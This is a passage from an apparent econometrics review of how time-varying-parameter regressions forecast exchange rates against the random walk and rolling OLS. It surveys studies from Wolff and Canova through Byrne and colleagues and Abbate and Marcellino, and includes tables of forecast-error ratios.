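- MSFE or RMSFE ratios, clearly labelled, against the random walk without drift, recursive OLS and every rolling window, all over the same months.
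- Each test's null hypothesis, its standard errors and the source of its critical values, especially if the theory assumes OLS.
- A plot of relative accuracy over time.
- Every currency, horizon, predictor, prior and window that the researcher tried, including those that failed.

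## What exchange-rate studies have found

Few exchange-rate studies compare a TVP model with rolling OLS, and hardly any estimate the drift variance by maximum likelihood. Most researchers have fixed the speed of drift in advance, picked it from a short list or estimated it by combining the data with a prior. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about tracking coefficients at a chosen speed and only indirect evidence about maximum likelihood.

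### The early successes

The first two studies favoured drifting coefficients. Wolff (1987) used money, output, interest rates and inflation as predictors in structural exchange-rate models with time-varying parameters. Schinasi and Swamy (1987, journal version 1989), in *The Out-of-Sample Forecasting Performance of Exchange Rate Models*, estimated the flexible-price model, the sticky-price model and a sticky-price model with the current account, each with fixed and with changing coefficients. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange Rate Predictability: Fact or Fiction?*, list both as monthly studies of the pound, the mark and the yen, with data from 1973 to 1984 for Wolff and from 1973 to 1980 for Schinasi and Swamy.

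Schinasi and Swamy mostly confirmed Meese and Rogoff's negative result when they held coefficients fixed, but an important subset of their models beat the random walk when coefficients could change. The best of these was generally the sticky-price model with the lagged exchange rate as an extra predictor. This model becomes a random walk when the coefficient on the lagged rate is one and the others are zero, so part of its success may come from its resemblance to the benchmark.

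Both studies, like Meese and Rogoff, related the exchange rate to fundamentals of the same date, so neither shows that anyone could have forecast these currencies at the time. The comparison between fixed and changing coefficients is still informative, because both versions use the same fundamentals. But it is evidence that changing coefficients help to explain exchange rates, which is easier than predicting them.

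The early studies could not have tested for statistical significance with the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, or with the later tests for nested models. Their samples were also very short. If Schinasi and Swamy's forecasts began in late 1976, as Meese and Rogoff's did, they covered about four years. By the same calculation as for the fluctuation test, the model's MSFE would then have to be about 10 percent below the random walk's for the difference to be significant.

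Wolff did not estimate the speed of drift from the data either. Byrne and colleagues describe the study as calibrated, meaning that the researcher chose the variances that set this speed. They object that calibration is subjective and may produce worse forecasts.

### Canova's weekly forecasts

Canova came closer to maximum likelihood and reported much larger gains. The weekly data ran from 1979 to 1987 and covered the dollar against the French franc, the Swiss franc, the mark, the pound and the yen, together with six 13-week interest rates. Each of the 11 variables depended on four lags of all 11, which gave the model 495 drifting coefficients. Fifteen parameters controlled the starting values, the speed of drift and how much information one market contributed to another. Canova chose the parameter values with the highest likelihood in a grid search, and these values made the coefficients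 follow random walks.

For 1986 and 1987, the model beat the random walk for every currency. Its mean squared error was 2 to 3 percent lower for one-week forecasts, 12 to 24 percent lower at 13 weeks and 26 to 49 percent lower at one year.

Canova tested these gains by simulation, which was unusual at the time. He generated 100 sets of artificial random walks, ran the model on each, and compared the results with those from the actual data. At one and 13 weeks, the gains for four of the five currencies were among the best 5 percent of the simulated results. The very large one-year gains were not significant for any currency. Two years of data contain at most two non-overlapping one-year changes, and the dollar fell for most of the period, so a model that caught this one decline would appear to forecast very well.

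The simulations also show that a model can beat the random walk by luck. Even when the artificial data were true random walks, the model had a lower mean squared error than the random walk forecast in about 22 percent of cases.

Canova repeated the exercise for other periods in the 1980s. The gains shrank, but the model still forecast better than the random walk for all five currencies. It is unclear how much parameter drift contributed. Canova names nonlinearity, the interest rates, and a prior that allowed for a four-week cycle in exchange rates as possible sources of the gains, and a comparison with the random walk cannot separate their effects.

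### Rossi's comparison with rolling OLS

Rossi's study of whether exchange rates are really random walks, published in a journal in 2006, compares the two methods most directly. It uses monthly data from March 1973 to December 1998 for the currencies of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan against the dollar. The predictors are past changes in relative money, relative output, the interest differential and the exchange rate itself. Because the fundamentals are lagged, the forecasts did not require their future values, unlike those in the studies of the 1980s.

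The regression has five coefficients with one lag of each predictor and nine with two lags. At each forecast date, Rossi chose both the number of lags and $\lambda$ for the TVP model by past forecast accuracy. The grid for $\lambda$ had six values, none of them zero, so the coefficients could drift slowly but the model could never reduce to recursive OLS. Rossi also used a larger grid as a check. The filter had a diffuse initialization.

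| Currency | Random walk | TVP model | Rolling OLS, 5 coefficients | Rolling OLS, 9 coefficients | Recursive OLS, 5 coefficients | p-value of stability test, 9 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| France | 3.10 | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 0.04 |
| Germany | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 0.05 |
| Italy | 3.23 | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.25 | 0.44 |
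| Japan | 3.58 | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 0.86 |

*RMSFE of one-month forecasts, in percent, from Rossi. The last column is for the QLR test.*

The TVP model beat the random walk only for Japan, by 0.01 percentage points (Diebold–Mariano p = 0.85). The ENC-NEW test did reject the random walk for Japan, which suggests that the forecasts contained some information, though too little to lower the error noticeably. The TVP model did worse than the random walk for the other four currencies, significantly so for France (p = 0.01).

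How the TVP model compares with rolling OLS depends on the number of coefficients. With five coefficients, the TVP model was clearly better for Canada, but the other four differences were all 0.01 percentage points, which could be rounding. With nine, the TVP model was better for every currency except Japan's. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the number of lags, which was not possible in the rolling regressions. A rolling regression on one lag of the exchange rate, without fundamentals, had an error of 1.32 for Canada and 3.14 for France. These errors were closer to the random walk's than those of any rolling regression with fundamentals.

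Estimation noise accounts for most of these numbers. Rossi plotted rolling coefficients with a window of about half the sample (roughly 155 months). If the forecasts used the same window, estimating nine coefficients instead of five should raise the RMSFE by about 1.3 percent, and the actual increase averages 1.5 percent. The TVP model's MSFE averages 2.3 percent above the random walk's, while five useless predictors would have raised the MSFE of recursive OLS by about 2.2 percent over the second half of the sample.

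The QLR stability test would have misled a forecaster who used it to decide which currencies to model with drifting coefficients. It found the clearest instability for France and Germany, where the TVP model forecast less accurately than the random walk, and none for Japan, where the TVP model forecast more accurately.

Rossi also jointly tested whether the coefficients are constant and equal to zero. With two lags, the QLR version of the test rejected this hypothesis at the 5 percent level for Canada and Germany. Rossi concludes that these currencies have some relationship with the fundamentals, but an unstable one. That is plausible and fits the earlier calculations. Instability that a full-sample test can detect may still be too small, or too hard to track, to be useful for forecasting.

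Another method in the same study assumed a single break at an unknown date and averaged the forecasts over all possible dates. For Japan, it had the lowest forecast error of any method, 3.55, when one lag of the exchange rate was the only predictor. When the fundamentals were added, it had the highest, 3.67 with one lag and 3.73 with two. The choice of predictors changed this method's accuracy far more than the treatment of instability changed the accuracy of the other methods.

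### Taylor rules that change over time

The later Bayesian studies are more favourable to time-varying parameter models, particularly at horizons of a year or more. In "Exchange Rate Predictability in a Changing World", Byrne and colleagues used quarterly data from 1973 to early 2013 for up to 17 currencies against the dollar. They estimated the drift variance by Bayesian simulation, with a prior based on data from 1974 to 1978.

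This model has two regressions, both with coefficients that drift over time. The first explains the interest differential using inflation, the output gap and the real exchange rate, and its coefficients change as central banks change their behaviour. The second uses the gap between the two countries' implied policy rates to forecast the exchange rate. Byrne and colleagues tried three versions of the Taylor rule. The table shows the number of currencies for which the model had a lower RMSFE than the random walk, as a range across the three versions.

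| Forecast period | Currencies | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 17 | 5–6 | 8–11 | 8–11 | 7–10 |
| 1999–2013 | 10 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 3 | 1–3 |
| 2007–2013 | 10 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 6–7 | 5–8 |

At the one-quarter horizon, the model beat the random walk for half of the currencies in only one of nine cases. Its successes came at longer horizons in the first and last periods, and both are weaker evidence than they appear. The first period has only 16 quarters, so three-year forecasts overlap almost completely, and eight of its 17 currencies were about to join the euro and moved closely together. The last period is part of the middle one, in which the model did poorly at every horizon, so its good results since 2007 must have followed bad ones from 1999 to 2006. A forecaster in 2007 could not have known that the model was about to improve.

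Byrne and colleagues also ran rolling regressions with constant-coefficient Taylor rules. These beat the random walk for at least half of the currencies only at horizons of eight and twelve quarters, whereas the TVP model also did so at four. This is some of the best evidence for a TVP model over a rolling window, although the two approaches differ in their Taylor rules as well as their forecasting regressions.

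A further check let only one set of coefficients drift at a time. When the Taylor rules drifted and the forecasting regression had constant coefficients, the results were very close to those of the full model and occasionally better. The results were worse with constant Taylor rules and a drifting forecasting regression. Most of the benefit therefore came from tracking how central banks set interest rates, and letting the coefficients of the exchange-rate regression drift added little. Interest rates are far more predictable than currencies, so they give a filter much more signal.

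For one-quarter forecasts based on purchasing power parity, the TVP model beat the random walk for 9 of 17 currencies in 1995–1998. A panel regression, which estimates one constant slope for all currencies, beat it for 14. Pooling currencies reduces estimation noise, and in this period that helped more than letting the coefficients change over time. In the two later periods, the TVP model beat the random walk for eight of ten currencies each time, while the panel regression did so for eight in the first and seven in the second.

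The choice of data also matters. The Taylor-rule results held when the pound replaced the dollar as the base currency, but they were somewhat weaker in monthly data. Other Taylor-rule results are just as sensitive to the sample. Byrne and colleagues report that Molodtsova and Papell's forecasts, with data to mid-2006, beat the random walk one month ahead for as many as 10 of 12 currencies, while Rossi's, with data to 2011, did so for 7 of 17, and for none at long horizons.

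### Letting the data weight the speeds of drift

In *On the Sources of Uncertainty in Exchange Rate Predictability*, Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro (2016) weighted 48 models each month by how well they had predicted so far, a method known as dynamic model averaging. Each model had an intercept, one of eight predictors and one of six forgetting factors between 0.90 and 1, which set how fast the coefficients could drift. They used monthly data from 1977 to May 2013 for eight currencies against the dollar.

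| Averages over eight currencies | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six forgetting factors | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Constant coefficients only | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

*RMSFE relative to the random walk's, averaged from the results of Byrne and colleagues.*

At one month, the random walk forecast best for all eight currencies, and allowing drift made the forecasts worse for seven of them. At twelve months, the model with drift forecast best for all eight, with an error 37 percent below the random walk's for the Australian dollar. Seven of the eight gains were significant at the 10 percent level under the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test. Three remained significant when Byrne and colleagues used a bootstrap that accounts for the search over many predictors.

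They attribute the difference between horizons to how clearly the data identify the speed of drift. At one month, the weights kept switching between slow and fast drift, and for the yen and the euro constant coefficients were about as probable as a forgetting factor of 0.96. At twelve months, the weights were concentrated on one or two factors between 0.90 and 0.96 for years at a time. The choice of predictor mattered little at either horizon.

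The twelve-month gains are large enough to deserve some suspicion. Overlapping changes look like fast drift even when no coefficient moves, so they could explain why the data favoured such low forgetting factors. With correct timing, that should make the forecasts worse. Suppose the exchange rate is a true random walk, and a model with only an intercept and a forgetting factor of 0.90 tries to forecast it:

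| Calculated RMSFE ratios for an unpredictable exchange rate | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter uses only completed changes | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Filter also uses the overlapping changes just before the one it forecasts | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The second row describes a timing error that is easy to make. In the earlier example of a twelve-month forecast made in December 2025, a program that steps the filter forward one observation would use the change from November 2025 to November 2026, which includes eleven of the twelve months being forecast. The ratios produced with this error are very close to the published averages of 1.03, 0.96 and 0.80.

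The same question arises in one of the paper's robustness checks, where the coefficients shrink by half every month. After twelve months such a coefficient is practically zero, so the forecast should match the random walk and the ratio should be about 1, but the reported ratios are 0.88 to 0.92. Byrne and colleagues state that every forecast uses only data available when it was made, and these comparisons do not prove otherwise. Still, a forecaster should replicate the long-horizon results before relying on them. The one-month results do not have this problem, because one-month changes do not overlap.

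The same study also comes close to comparing drifting coefficients with rolling OLS. Byrne and colleagues re-estimated their models on a moving ten-year window, once letting the coefficients drift within the window and once holding them constant. At a one-month horizon, constant coefficients gave lower errors for all eight currencies, though often by very little. Drifting coefficients gave lower errors for seven currencies at three months and for five at twelve months.

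At the one-month horizon, simple averages of constant-coefficient forecasts had errors within 0.3 percent of the random walk's. Byrne and colleagues discuss earlier work on model averaging by Wright, who found small improvements over the random walk with a tight prior centred on no predictability, and none with a loose prior. Both findings suggest that, at short horizons, keeping the predicted changes small matters more than modelling how the coefficients move.

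### Changing slopes or changing volatility?

Letting volatility change over time appears to be more useful than letting slopes change. Abbate and Marcellino (2016), in *Point, interval and density forecasts of exchange rates with time-varying parameter models*, forecast nine currencies against the dollar from 1986 to 2015, using monthly data that start in 1976. They fixed the forgetting factor for the slopes at 0.99 and gave the latest month a 4 percent weight when updating the error variance. Some of their models forecast each currency from its own past, and others forecast all nine together, with or without interest rates, inflation and output growth.

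| Model | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One currency at a time, drifting | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Nine currencies, constant | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Nine currencies, drifting | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| Nine currencies and fundamentals, constant | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Nine currencies and fundamentals, drifting | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.43 |

*MSFE relative to the random walk's, averaged over nine currencies from Abbate and Marcellino's results. The drifting models also have changing volatility.*

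At the one-month horizon, at least one drifting model was significantly better than the random walk for four of the nine currencies, by 2 to 5 percent. At longer horizons the drifting models did badly, and those with fundamentals did worst. For the Swiss franc at two years, the MSFE of the largest drifting model was three times the random walk's.

Byrne and colleagues found the opposite, with drifting coefficients hurting forecasts at one month and helping at twelve. The two studies differ in many ways. One difference directly relevant to the timing question is that Abbate and Marcellino forecast one month at a time and feed each forecast into the next, so their estimation never involves overlapping changes. A weakness of their method is that errors in dozens of coefficients compound over 24 steps. Even so, the conflicting results give little support to a general rule that drifting coefficients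 work better at long horizons.

The drifting models were much better at measuring uncertainty. A 68 percent forecast interval should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. At one month, the single-currency drifting model's intervals did so 69 to 73 percent of the time. The intervals from a random walk with constant variance contained every outcome and were far too wide to be useful. Abbate and Marcellino attribute the largest improvements to changing volatility. In the model with fundamentals, forecasts were worse with changing slopes than with constant slopes, but changing volatility improved them at horizons of up to a year.

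They also found that trading each month on the drifting models' forecasts would have earned an investor higher average returns than a random walk strategy, but with higher risk. An investor would have paid the most to switch to the model with both drift and fundamentals, though the amount was not large.

### How the studies set the drift

| Study | How the researchers set the speed of drift | Result against the random walk at the shortest horizon |
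|---|---|---|
| Wolff | Calibration | Favourable, with fundamentals of the same date |
| Canova | Highest likelihood on a grid | 2–3 percent lower mean squared error for all five currencies |
| Rossi | Past forecast errors, six values of λ | Better for one of five currencies |
| Byrne and colleagues, Taylor rules | Bayesian estimate, prior from 1974–1978 | Better for between a tenth and half of the currencies |
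| Byrne and colleagues, sources of uncertainty | Weighted average over six forgetting factors | Worse for all eight currencies |
| Abbate and Marcellino | Forgetting factor fixed at 0.99 | About equal on average |

Only Canova chose the drift by maximizing the likelihood, and that study did not include rolling OLS. Byrne and colleagues experimented with maximum likelihood in their Taylor-rule study but based their conclusions on the Bayesian estimates. The forecasting literature therefore contains almost no direct comparison of a TVP regression estimated by maximum likelihood with rolling OLS.

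Studies that use "time-varying coefficients" also let them change at different speeds. A forgetting factor of 0.90 in monthly data gives a gain of about 0.1, five times the largest long-run gain in Rossi's grid. Abbate and Marcellino's factor of 0.99 gives a gain of 0.01, in the middle of that grid. A study's finding that time-varying coefficients failed or succeeded therefore applies to the speed it used.

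### What the whole literature adds

Rossi's 2013 survey found that models with changing coefficients had not had much success against the random walk. Later studies have not overturned that judgement at the one-month horizon.

Jackson and Magkonis collected 8,413 ratios of a model's RMSFE to that of a random walk from just under 50 studies. The average ratio was 1.042, so the models' forecasts were, on average, less accurate than the random walk's. They regressed the logarithm of the ratio on the type of economic model, the estimation method, the data and the horizon, averaging over many possible sets of explanatory variables.

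Nonlinear methods had an RMSFE about 5 percent higher than otherwise similar linear regressions (coefficient 0.053), and an MSFE about 11 percent higher. An ordinary regression with standard errors that allow for several results from the same study gives nearly the same RMSFE estimate, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 10 percent. Using purchasing power parity instead of a monetary model lowered the RMSFE by about 7 percent, and using panel data lowered it by about 3 percent. Each additional month of forecast horizon lowered it by about 0.2 percent.

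Estimation noise could produce a penalty of about 5 percent. By the earlier rule of thumb, tracking five constant coefficients with $\lambda = 0.045$ would raise the MSFE by the same 11 percent. But the estimate does not measure how much drifting coefficients worsen forecasts, because Jackson and Magkonis's nonlinear category also includes threshold, smooth-transition and Markov-switching models. These let coefficients jump between a few regimes or depend on the size of a deviation, and they can forecast poorly for quite different reasons.

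The nonlinear category also leaves out some TVP studies. Jackson and Magkonis list Wolff and Canova as nonlinear, but Schinasi and Swamy as linear, even though that study was about changing coefficients. They count a later paper by Byrne and colleagues, which uses the same sample and currencies as the study of forgetting factors, as model averaging. That category did no better or worse than linear regressions. Some of the most favourable results for drifting coefficients may therefore have improved the results of the methods that the nonlinear group is compared with.

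The 8,413 results are also far from independent, because one study can contribute hundreds of ratios from the same currencies and years. Researchers may have tried nonlinear methods mainly on samples where linear ones had already failed. Jackson and Magkonis found that articles in the most prestigious journals reported ratios about 3 percent lower, which they interpret as publication bias.

The most serious gap in the data for choosing between a TVP model and rolling OLS is that most of the studies did not report whether they used a rolling or an expanding window. Jackson and Magkonis therefore could not include that distinction in their regression. Their linear group mixes rolling OLS with recursive OLS, so the meta-analysis cannot show which of the two a TVP model should replace.
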